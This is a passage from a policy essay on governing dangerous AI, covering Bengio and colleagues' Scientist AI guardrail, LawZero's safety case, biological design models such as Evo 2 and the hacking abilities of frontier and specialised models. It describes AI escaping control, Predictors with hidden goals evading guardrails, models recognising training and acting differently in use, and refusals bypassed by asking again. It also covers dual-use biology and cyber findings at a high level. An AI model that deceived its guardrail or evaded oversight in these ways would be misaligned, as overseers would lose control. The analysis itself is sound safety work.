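A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose a poisoner asks about fifty recipes. The system may harmlessly report that forty-nine have almost no chance of working, then refuse to answer about the fiftieth, which gives the poisoner a good idea of which one to try. The system could avoid this by refusing every question about making the toxin, whatever the answer. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper allows for this, since the guardrail it proposes could judge questions as well as answers.

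Refusing every request can also cause harm, since a doctor treating a poisoned patient may urgently need to know how the toxin behaves. The log-odds rule is based on the assumption that refusing is safer than answering, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where this is false need a separate analysis.

### Who defines harm, and who may ask

The system's designers decide which outcomes count as harmful. They would describe these outcomes in ordinary language, and the Predictor would allow for different interpretations of the description. Bengio and colleagues say people should decide what counts as harmful, and call this a very difficult moral question that they do not resolve.

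The choice of what counts as harm could change the result in all three domains. If a designer counted only deaths, the guardrail might let a user learn how to make a toxin that blinds people. A security company's guardrail would need to distinguish criminal break-ins from tests that the network's owner had ordered. An army could count only harm to its own side, and its guardrail would then help it use a weapon more safely but would not protect the weapon's targets.

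The thresholds also come from outside the system. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the thresholds should reflect "our risk tolerance[s]", without saying whose. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. A company that used it would presumably want a say in the threshold, because it would lose customers whenever the guardrail refused a legitimate request, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an epidemic.

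A regulator could make this decision instead of the company. Bengio and colleagues require the code around the Predictor to use explicit, audited criteria. This would help the regulator, because inspecting a written definition of harm and a numerical threshold is easier than working out why a chatbot refuses some requests and not others. A law could, for instance, set a stricter threshold for questions about dangerous viruses.

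Whether an answer is dangerous also depends on who is asking. A question about how a virus evades antibodies is routine from a vaccine company and alarming from someone who has threatened to start an epidemic. The guardrail can use only the information in its context, and a user may type a false job title. The system should treat the title as a claim rather than a fact, but it would still have to estimate whether the claim is true. A company that checked its customers' identities could provide much better evidence.

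The context should probably include earlier questions too. Since the Predictor keeps no memory, a patient user could otherwise split a weapon design into many harmless-looking questions. Bengio and colleagues make this history an optional part of the context. Leaving it out seems unwise for a model that answers questions about viruses, although including it would require the company to keep records of what its customers ask.

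### What the 2025 paper says about weapons, hacking and the law

Bengio and colleagues mention biology, hacking and weapons several times in their 2025 paper, usually as examples of what an AI that had escaped human control might do. In one scenario, such an AI secretly prepares a contagious and lethal virus and releases it. They point out that even if a friendly superintelligence designed a vaccine, it might not stop the epidemic quickly, because clinical trials and manufacturing would still take months or years. The delay would be the same if a human user released the virus.

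In early 2025, they noted that AI models already did well on basic hacking challenges and had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. They expect that both criminals and rogue AIs could use superhuman skill at cyberattacks.

The Scientist AI paper says less about weapons that select targets. It lists decisions about human life in war among the high-stakes uses that will need trustworthy AI, and warns that somebody might turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent for military purposes. It proposes no limit on military use.

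Bengio and colleagues' advice on narrow AI treats hacking and biology differently. They suggest that a general Scientist AI could generate the data to train narrow models, and that developers should choose the subject carefully so that a narrow model has no expertise that could help it escape, such as persuasion or hacking. A hacking model would be a bad choice by this standard, but a virology model would pass, since knowing about biological viruses does not help a program get out of a computer. They also cite biology as a field where narrow AI has already brought advances.

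Most of the other proposals rank the risks the same way, and here the ranking affects what people would build. The Scientist AI paper proposes a guardrail to reject dangerous or unethical experiments that the system might propose. That would help when the system designs the experiment, but not when a virologist designs it and uses a separate narrow model for one step.

To counter misuse in general, they rely on guardrails, security around the system and the law. They write that "none of these risks can be mitigated by technical solutions alone", and call for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and treaties. They do not draft any of these, not even a law requiring other developers to use a guardrail.

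(They also cite biology as a precedent for caution. Governments have applied the precautionary principle to research that makes viruses more dangerous, and the authors want the same attitude towards superintelligence.)

### LawZero's safety case

LawZero presents its main technical result, the 2026 paper, as a formal safety case. The paper addresses the danger that training might accidentally produce a Predictor with hidden goals. To cause a disaster, such a Predictor would have to get past its own guardrail by underestimating the risk in a coordinated way across many questions.

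Bengio and colleagues first sort all possible Predictors into bands, according to how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

**P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R**

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, to use invented numbers, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

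The authors argue that R is small because very few random systems would happen to tell the right set of coordinated lies. They argue that C is small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so does not push it towards those lies. The reasoning is plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system.

Even if the result holds, it does not cover a poisoner who may need only one true answer, because the theorem is about a Predictor that misleads people many times. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor. They also exclude questions designed to trick the system, isolated honest mistakes, and the safety of any agent built with the Predictor. LawZero gives the public much the same warning in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

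A safety case like this one covers only hidden goals, so if a regulator accepted it, the developer could still sell a system that helps people make weapons. To prevent this, the regulator would have to ask for a second argument about what users can do with the system.

In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero says that familiar tricks for getting around a chatbot's safeguards probably won't work on the Predictor, although it wants more study. If a user tells the system to ignore its instructions, the system only learns that somebody wrote those words. This is a good reason to expect resistance to commands and flattery, but it is less reassuring about a competent chemist who asks a sober question and hides its purpose.

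The guardrail also has to detect the danger. The Predictor's estimates are limited by its data, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data would be enough to assess the relevant hazards. For example, laboratories may never have studied what a particular change to a virus does. A good Predictor should then report its uncertainty, and the designers would have to decide whether that uncertainty is a reason to refuse.

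The first guardrails will probably have weaker guarantees, because the short-term plan from 2025 is to adapt an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people, and only later to train a Scientist AI from scratch. Another study that LawZero lists among its research gives a reason for caution about such models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of several language models, in some cases by a method that developers also use in training, and the models could often identify which sentence had been affected. The researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to recognise that it is in training. A model that could do this might behave differently once in use.

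LawZero also lists a non-technical overview of Scientist AI, but no policy proposal on who may use the system or for what. That leaves only the 2025 paper's general appeal for laws and treaties.

### Building an agent around the Predictor

A common objection to passive systems is that anyone can make them active. A user could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, have a simple program carry out the answer, put the results into the next question, and repeat. If the goal were a dangerous new weapon, the Predictor would be doing the planning for a weapons programme. Its lack of memory would not prevent this, because the questions would contain all the information it needed.

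Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that a guardrail should screen each question and answer, and that it must be at least as capable as the system it guards so that the system cannot easily evade it. They also rely on security and the law to stop people from running the system without a guardrail.

The reply is convincing when the system runs on a company's own computers. Each step of the plan then goes through the guardrail, and if the company keeps a history, the guardrail can check the plan as a whole.

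The guardrail offers much weaker protection when someone else has a copy of the system. It is separate code around the Predictor, so a thief could leave it out. The Predictor would not refuse dangerous requests, because the consequences of its answers do not affect what it answers. LawZero acknowledges that its training does not produce "a saint". A stolen chatbot that had been trained to refuse such requests would still provide a little protection. Publishing the weights of a powerful Scientist AI would therefore be especially risky. The developer might also lose Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems, which have to stay passive after modest modification.

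LawZero itself intends to build agents. It describes agentic extensions as a direction of its current research, and it suggested in its 2025 plan that turning a guarded Scientist AI into an agent would be a good starting point for safer agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a system might work. An outer program receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor then forecasts the consequences. Further checks, partly independent of the Predictor, would catch some of its errors.

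The designers and their critics agree that people can build an agent around the Predictor, but they disagree about how much protection the guardrail will then give. The Predictor is non-agentic, but the product that a customer buys may not be, so a regulator would need to examine the whole product.

### Guarding a narrow model

Bengio and colleagues also propose Scientist AI as a guardrail for narrow AIs, such as self-driving cars. This might also work for a virology model. A customer would enter a virus's genome, the model would propose a change, and the guardrail would estimate the risk before the customer saw the result. This would add protection that the model lacks, since it receives only a genome and has no way to find out what the customer wants it for.

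But the guardrail would have to understand genomes. An adapted language model might know a lot of virology from textbooks but be unable to tell what a new sequence does. By the paper's own standard, the guardrail should be at least as capable as the virology model.

But a system that can reliably recognise a more dangerous virus would also help someone trying to design one. An attacker who stole it could generate thousands of variants with a cruder program and keep the ones the guardrail would block. The most sensible arrangement is probably for a few well-protected organisations to run the guardrail and for laboratories to send them designs to check. The laboratories might well object to showing outsiders their unpublished work, and the operators would need the kind of security that people now expect of laboratories that store the viruses themselves.

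## Biology: whether a narrow model that only answers can be dangerous

Guarding a narrow virology model in this way would be expensive, and worthwhile only if the model adds to the danger. Aguirre's test gives some reason to doubt that it does, because a biological design model has no goals, knows only biology and leaves all the laboratory work to its user. Yet Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, warn that such tools, which they call "narrow but highly capable", could help people with several steps in developing a biological weapon. The published evidence supports parts of both views.

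### What biological design models do

The largest of these models work much like a chatbot, but they read and write DNA or proteins instead of English. One of the best documented is Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe how they trained it to predict the next letter of DNA, using 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. The finished model can give any sequence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its letters:

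**P(sequence) = P(first letter) × P(second | first) × P(third | first two) × …**

Biologists can use this to judge mutations. If changing one letter of a human gene makes the sequence much less probable, evolution has probably tended to remove such changes, and the mutation may cause disease. Brixi and colleagues tested this on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The model can also write DNA by continuing a sequence the user has started.

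Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each letter of data, so Evo 2 needed about 6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion, or 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. Brixi and colleagues give the same figure, and they list these estimates for other large biology models:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Access |
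|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10^24 | Open weights, data and code |
| ESM3 Large | 1.07 × 10^24 | Closed |
| xTrimo Large | 6.00 × 10^23 | Closed |
| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10^22 | Open weights and data |

ESM3 works with proteins instead of DNA. The developer's announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, also puts its training compute at just over 10^24 FLOP.

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI systems, covers 1,196 models. The few with compute estimates took between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP to train, and even the largest used only about a hundredth of the compute of a frontier language model. Epoch AI thinks that a lack of good data limits these models more than a lack of compute, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. If so, compute thresholds are a poor guide to which biology models are dangerous.

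### From a design to a harmful agent

Someone who wants to use a model's design has to obtain the DNA, make it work in living cells and test the result, which takes skill, materials and money. Evo 2's developers consider testing a major challenge because making large DNA molecules and inserting them into cells is slow and expensive, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI model*. Many designs also fail. *Agentic AI for trustworthy synthetic microbial genomics* points out that a computer-generated genome can look plausible without being valid.

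The clearest published example concerns bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* reports that researchers used the model to design complete phage genomes and tested 285 of them, of which 16, or about 6 per cent, worked. The genomes had only 11 genes and experts tested them, but a passive model had still written the whole genome of a working virus. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, written after July 2025 by a Washington think tank, judged that easy design of novel organisms was still well beyond the best AI systems. A 6 per cent success rate in an expert laboratory is consistent with that judgement, but the phage results suggest that AI systems are getting closer.

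DNA suppliers are another obstacle, since many check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. According to *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that do both. CSIS warns that fixed lists will not be enough once novel organisms are easy to design. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) includes checks before DNA synthesis among its priorities, along with filters for the design tools themselves. Checks on DNA orders work whatever software produced the design, including unregulated software.

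### Evidence that narrow models add to the danger

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published in 2022 by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an experiment with a narrow model. Their company normally used the model to find medicines and avoid toxic molecules. For a conference on weapons control, they had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

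The researchers made none of these molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted or how hard they would be to produce. The experiment also concerned chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person. But it did show that a narrow model that only answers can produce dangerous designs, even if it was built for a harmless purpose.

RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British one, later rated 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools for potential misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they marked 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning a closer look is needed. Some of the Red tools can predict which mutations might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. These are expert ratings of what a tool could contribute to misuse, not records of harm. Because the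 sample consisted of leading tools, the share rated Red can't be generalized to all biology models.

In Hopkins's view, general chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could make a biological weapon, whereas some biological models could also make the worst weapons worse. For example, a chatbot might explain how to make a known pathogen that doctors can already treat, while a biological model might help design one that evades those treatments. Keeping a model narrow does little to reduce this second danger.

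The best evidence on the first danger is a randomised trial that Hong and co-authors published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let some use chatbots, while the rest had only the internet. Of the chatbot users, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. If the groups were about the same size, about four chatbot users and five of the others completed it.

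Nearly everyone in the trial failed with or without a chatbot, which is good evidence that laboratory work is hard for beginners but weaker evidence that chatbots don't help. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the chatbots' effect on the success rate, from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 better. The trial therefore can't rule out that chatbots nearly double a novice's chance of success. The chatbots date from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The trial did not test trained biologists or biological design models.

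By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that other controlled trials found significant gains for people with modest scientific backgrounds. The two sets of findings may be compatible, since AI could improve someone's knowledge without giving them hands-on skill.

How dangerous a design model is depends heavily on its user. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a RAND scoring tool reflects this by combining the capacity of the people involved with the kind of biological change they want to make. A passive model probably adds little to what a novice can do, because the novice will fail in the laboratory. A professional with a well-equipped laboratory has already overcome that obstacle and may gain a lot. Passivity therefore seems to lower the risk mostly by limiting who can exploit the model, but the people it excludes are the ones least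 able to cause a catastrophe.

The overall risk may not be high today. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study on AI and biosecurity in August 2026, says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", although the technology is advancing fast.

### Leaving out hazardous data

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that safety must depend mostly on controls outside the design model, because the model usually can't refuse a harmful request. The main safeguard developers can build into the model is to keep it from learning dangerous information.

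Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without any genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals and plants. In tests, the model was poor at predicting the sequences of these viruses, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked. When testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random.

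This is good evidence about the model as released. But Evo 2's weights are public, and Brixi and colleagues admit that further training might undo the safeguard, which it did, at least in part. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of them trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting other such sequences and which variants of the Covid-19 virus escape immunity. Leaving out data therefore protects an open-weight model only from people who lack the data or the skill to put it back. The result doesn't show that anyone could use the retrained model to design a working human virus, because the comparison was with a model that its makers had deliberately weakened.

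(Much of this evidence comes from a small circle. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins assessed Evo 2's safety, was an author of the Evo 2 paper and also worked on the study that retrained the model. This shows some willingness to find fault with one's own work, but more independent tests would be welcome.)

Few developers take even this precaution. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95 per cent of frontier language models but only 1.4 per cent of the other models in its database. Many of those others probably need none, since a model that designs enzymes for detergent poses little threat. But only 2.5 per cent of all the models had a documented risk assessment, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the developer considered the risks.

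### The test case

Consider a passive biological design model with published weights, trained with about 10^24 FLOP. It is about the size of ESM3 Large and as freely available as Evo 2. Suppose that RAND's assessors would rate it Red. The proposals would treat it as follows, in addition to whatever fault-based liability already exists:

| Proposal | Kind of control | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
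| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | Fault-based liability; perhaps a licence | No strict liability and no registration. The authorities may ask for a safety case before release. |
| *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's briefs | Perhaps prohibition | No training licence. On the stricter reading, the model is illegal without a safety case about capabilities of concern. |
| Treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Licence or prohibition | Inspectors must approve training up to 10^24 FLOP. Above that it is illegal without an exception. |
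| US bill (Sanders and Casar) | Probably nothing | The model lacks breadth and could not overthrow a government. |
| UK bill (ControlAI and Sobel) | Probably nothing | People control the important steps, so the model has no skill "independently". |
| Comprehensive AI Services (Drexler) | Nothing | The model is already a bounded service. |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Voluntary design safeguard | The developer can add a guardrail, but users of the published weights can leave it out. |

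The treaty is the strictest, though for reasons unrelated to biology. ESM3 Large and Evo 2 would be slightly over its limit, while the small virology models that cause more concern would fall below it. People could still use Evo 2, because the treaty allows continued use of models trained before it took effect. A developer of a useful new model could ask for an exception, perhaps as medical technology.

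Under ControlAI's plan, the developer would probably rent chips from a company with a compute licence, because a data centre at that licence's threshold would take nearly four months to train the model. That company would have to check who the developer was, but not what the model was for.

How Aguirre's proposal treats Evo 2 depends on whether the model counts as narrow, which isn't obvious. Brixi and colleagues describe its abilities as "generalist" because it can judge many kinds of mutation without specific training. Arc Institute also cites a study in which Evo 2 learned a new task from examples in the prompt. An official could plausibly say that Evo 2 meets Aguirre's definition of a general system within biology, and move it up to the tier that requires registration and audits. But the more natural reading is probably that a model confined to biology is narrow. In that case, any move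 to a higher tier would have to rest on footnote 122, which moves expert virology systems up.

### Changing one feature at a time

Multiplying the training compute by ten brings the model to about 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would have to report to a regulator under Aguirre's scheme and, just above that level, get a training licence under ControlAI's. The treaty would clearly forbid the training run unless the developer got an exception. Neither bill would treat the larger model differently from the original. Yet if Epoch AI is right about data, the larger model might be only a little more dangerous. Adding a small set of hazardous data could increase the danger more without triggering any of these rules.

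With closed access, customers would send questions to the developer's computers and never receive the weights. This would change the risk more than the rules. The compute limits and the model's tier in Aguirre's proposal would stay the same. ControlAI's rule might become easier to satisfy if a safety case is allowed to rely on customer checks. A guardrail like Scientist AI's would become much more useful, since customers could not remove it.

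Closed access is one of the better protections available. EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions of ESM3 only through its own service and has published the weights of a small one. Epoch AI notes that the developer filtered viral and other pathogen data out of the open version's training set. *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, from the non-profit security organisation the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a more general framework with risk levels for models, tiers of access and checks that users are legitimate. But only 3.8 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely through a service like EvolutionaryScale's.

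A developer can close access to a model only before releasing it. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 article, concentrates on this period. It says that evaluators should account for abilities the model might plausibly gain from additional biological data. This would address the weakness in Aguirre's definition of narrowness, which doesn't cover later modification.

The proposals' treatment of the model changes most when it is connected to an automated laboratory. An agent could then choose designs, have robots test them and use the results to improve the next round. The combined system is strong in autonomy as well as intelligence, so Aguirre would require registration, a safety case and audits. It would lose the safe harbour for passive systems but keep those for narrow systems and small compute, so it would still avoid strict liability. Under the British bill, it might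 have a dangerous skill "independently", and improving it could then be a serious crime if the improvement could also be seen as a step towards superintelligence. The treaty would treat the model as it did before.

This change probably matters for safety too, since a lack of laboratory skill stops most people and robots could supply some of it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body, pays particular attention to agents' use of design tools. Hopkins says that language models can already work directly with biological models. According to Axios, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, a step in developing drugs. The company does not offer these research abilities for general use in its most capable model.

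With open weights, however, someone unknown to the developer may connect the model to a laboratory. A rule that applies only to developers would either fail to cover this or blame them for something they could not control. A separate duty on whoever runs the automated laboratory would make more sense, because inspectors can visit the laboratory.

### A lower threshold for biology

*(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that the 2023 US executive order on AI singled out any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a separate threshold of 10^23, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* says that developers of models above this lower threshold had to tell the federal government about their cybersecurity, adversarial testing and other efforts to manage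 risk. They did not need permission to train or release the models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The test case would be ten times over this limit, and Evo 2, ESM3 Large and xTrimo Large would also exceed it. If ControlAI adopted the same figure for its training licence, officials would see the developer's plans before training began. The idea is attractive because it accounts for subject matter but still gives officials a number to check.

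The limit has some gaps, though. A general language model that also learned a lot of biology would not count as "primarily" biological. Models trained on molecular structures or toxicity measurements might not count either, since these are not sequences. AlphaFold and Evo 1 would fall well below the limit. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database build on an existing model, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. Many of these would also fall below the limit unless officials counted the compute used to train the original model, as Aguirre would.

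Lowering the limit further would catch more small models, but most would be harmless and would come from university laboratories with no lawyers. Hopkins thinks very few biological models currently deserve the same government evaluations as frontier systems. She would choose them by their training data, generality, autonomy and ability to work with other models, as well as their size. Applying these criteria requires more judgement than applying a single number, but they are closer to what makes a biological model dangerous.

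### Tiered access to hazardous data

Bloomfield and colleagues would instead control the data. Anyone can rent computers and download code, but measurements of what a virus does come from expensive experiments by skilled people. The authors propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data:

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
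| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals | Only for researchers with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Only for approved uses |
| BDL-4 | Variants with enhanced traits of this kind, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Only after advance screening |

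At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers in Britain and the United States already use similar systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models. The operator could forbid researchers to take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, so someone who trained the test-case model there could not publish it.

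An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, using a simple tool from the board, and a committee would review the classification.

The proposal covers only new data and would leave existing public data public, so it would affect future models more than present ones. It also assumes that models learn dangerous abilities mainly from measurements of what viruses do, which Bloomfield and colleagues say needs testing. Some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If larger models could do this well for the traits that matter, the levels would need revision. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because data crosses borders easily.

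### The cost to medicine

Scientists have a serious objection to all such limits. Open data is one reason biology advances quickly, and vaccine designers need to know how viruses evade immunity. Past controls also give scientists reason to distrust new ones. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the committees guarding human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer a request. Researchers have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

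In her interview with Axios, Guerra responds that governments can fund large new collections of biological data to help cure diseases and still reserve the most easily misused parts for legitimate scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues offer more specific assurances. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. Congress would help pay for the secure computers so that small laboratories could use them. During a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible. They also argue that securing the most hazardous data would let developers publish more models openly, because fewer people could retrain the models to cause harm.

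GISAID, an international database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, is a modest precedent. Hopkins cites it as an example of checking that users are legitimate. Epoch AI found 38 models that used GISAID data, which suggests that a simple check on users need not stop research. But the controls at BDL-3 and BDL-4 are much stricter, and nobody has tried them on AI training at this scale.

The reply is convincing for biology as a whole, since most researchers would never face a restriction, but less convincing for virologists, who would bear nearly all the burden and include the people who make vaccines. How much the scheme would slow them down depends on how fast the committees work, so it would be sensible to begin with BDL-4 alone and publish the waiting times before extending the controls.

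## Cyber: whether dangerous hacking skill can be separated from general ability

Restricting hazardous data, as biologists have proposed for viruses, would do little about hacking, because a hacking model can learn from ordinary source code and published reports of old flaws, which anyone can download. Governments would have to control the models, their users or both. Most of the proposals control general models much more tightly than narrow ones, so if a narrow system can be dangerous at hacking, it would face much looser controls than a general one.

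### Three kinds of hacking system

Some programs only look for flaws in other software. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. More elaborate systems also write an exploit, which uses the flaw to break in, or a patch, which repairs it. From 2014 to 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which such systems attacked and defended specially written programs without human help. They had no large language models, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues' *SoK* (2026). Narrow systems have therefore been able to hack autonomously for about ten years, at least against artificial targets.

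A developer can also tune a general language model by training it further on security work. It is cheaper to leave the model unchanged and package it with security tools, instructions and an interface that accepts only security questions.

Other general models can hack even though nobody built them mainly for that. Finding a flaw takes many of the same skills as writing good software, and a long attack takes the same persistence as any other long task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which have some of the best published test results, seem to be such models.

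### What the general models can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

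A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. The newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is more impressive because no model had completed it before.

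Neither simulation had anyone defending the network, and neither penalized the models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Because Astra might have learned about older flaws in training, OpenAI tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra wrote working exploits far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In other tests, experts had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened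 operating system, and it succeeded against both.

This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, so outside confirmation would be valuable. But the classification also required OpenAI to add safeguards, and the company delayed parts of the release while it added them.

The risk already exists in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the break-in at Hugging Face by test agents as one sign that the risk is growing.

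### Flaw-finding systems and smaller models

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. Together the systems found 54 of these and patched 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The average cost was about $152 per task. The teams found another 83 flaws in a follow-up that ended in March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

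The contest rewarded defence. Teams earned points for finding an input that crashed a program and more points for patching the flaw. Breaking into a system takes more than crashing a program, but an attacker would often start from the same discovery.

These systems had a narrow purpose but contained general models. Zhang and colleagues describe large differences in how the teams used these models. BugBuster relied on fuzzing and used language models only for supporting tasks, such as suggesting inputs. Buttercup used mid-tier models where conventional tools fell short, because its makers thought the best models weren't needed if problems were divided well. RoboDuck used language models for as much of the work as possible. DARPA promised to publish all seven systems as open source, so others can probably add newer models to them.

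Several studies suggest that much smaller models can also find flaws. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, did poorly even with worked examples in the prompt, but could match or beat the leading flaw detectors after tuning. Another method is to distil the skill from a larger model. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that this approach found nine previously unreported flaws.

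*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that method matters more than scale. It compares six leading general models with two specialised ones. When the general models judged pieces of source code, they wrongly flagged between 10 and 50 per cent of the sound ones. A specialised model that runs on a single graphics chip wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent, and about 90 per cent of its warnings were correct. A second test used five web applications with 118 known flaws. The general models found 4 to 8 per cent of the flaws unaided and 10 to 19 per cent with security tools, while specialised agents that followed a structured testing method found more than half of the flaws within a given family.

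Most of this work measures detection, which is only the start of an attack. A system that accurately detects flaws in a single function might fail at a 32-step intrusion, where it has to choose its next move and recover from mistakes. False alarms matter less to an attacker than to a defender, since an attacker can try each suspected flaw and see whether it works. A specialised agent may also have a general model inside it, so good results from such agents don't prove that a narrow system can have the skill.

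### Who may use the security versions

AI companies have released several general models in special versions, or on special terms, for security work. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* lists one of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, among the models that do well on AISI's network simulation. With Astra, the difference is largely in permissions. OpenAI is opening its advanced security functions first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other customers get the model with stricter safeguards, which OpenAI admits will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a security testing alliance with other companies.

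Restricting access to the most capable models mainly delays the spread of their hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open-weight models would catch up with the April version of Mythos Preview by about November 2026, though AISI warns that they may not repeat such a large jump. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but it usually complied when AISI asked again. Price is not a major obstacle either. A full-length attempt at a network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro also made less progress.

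### A program that only breaks into computers

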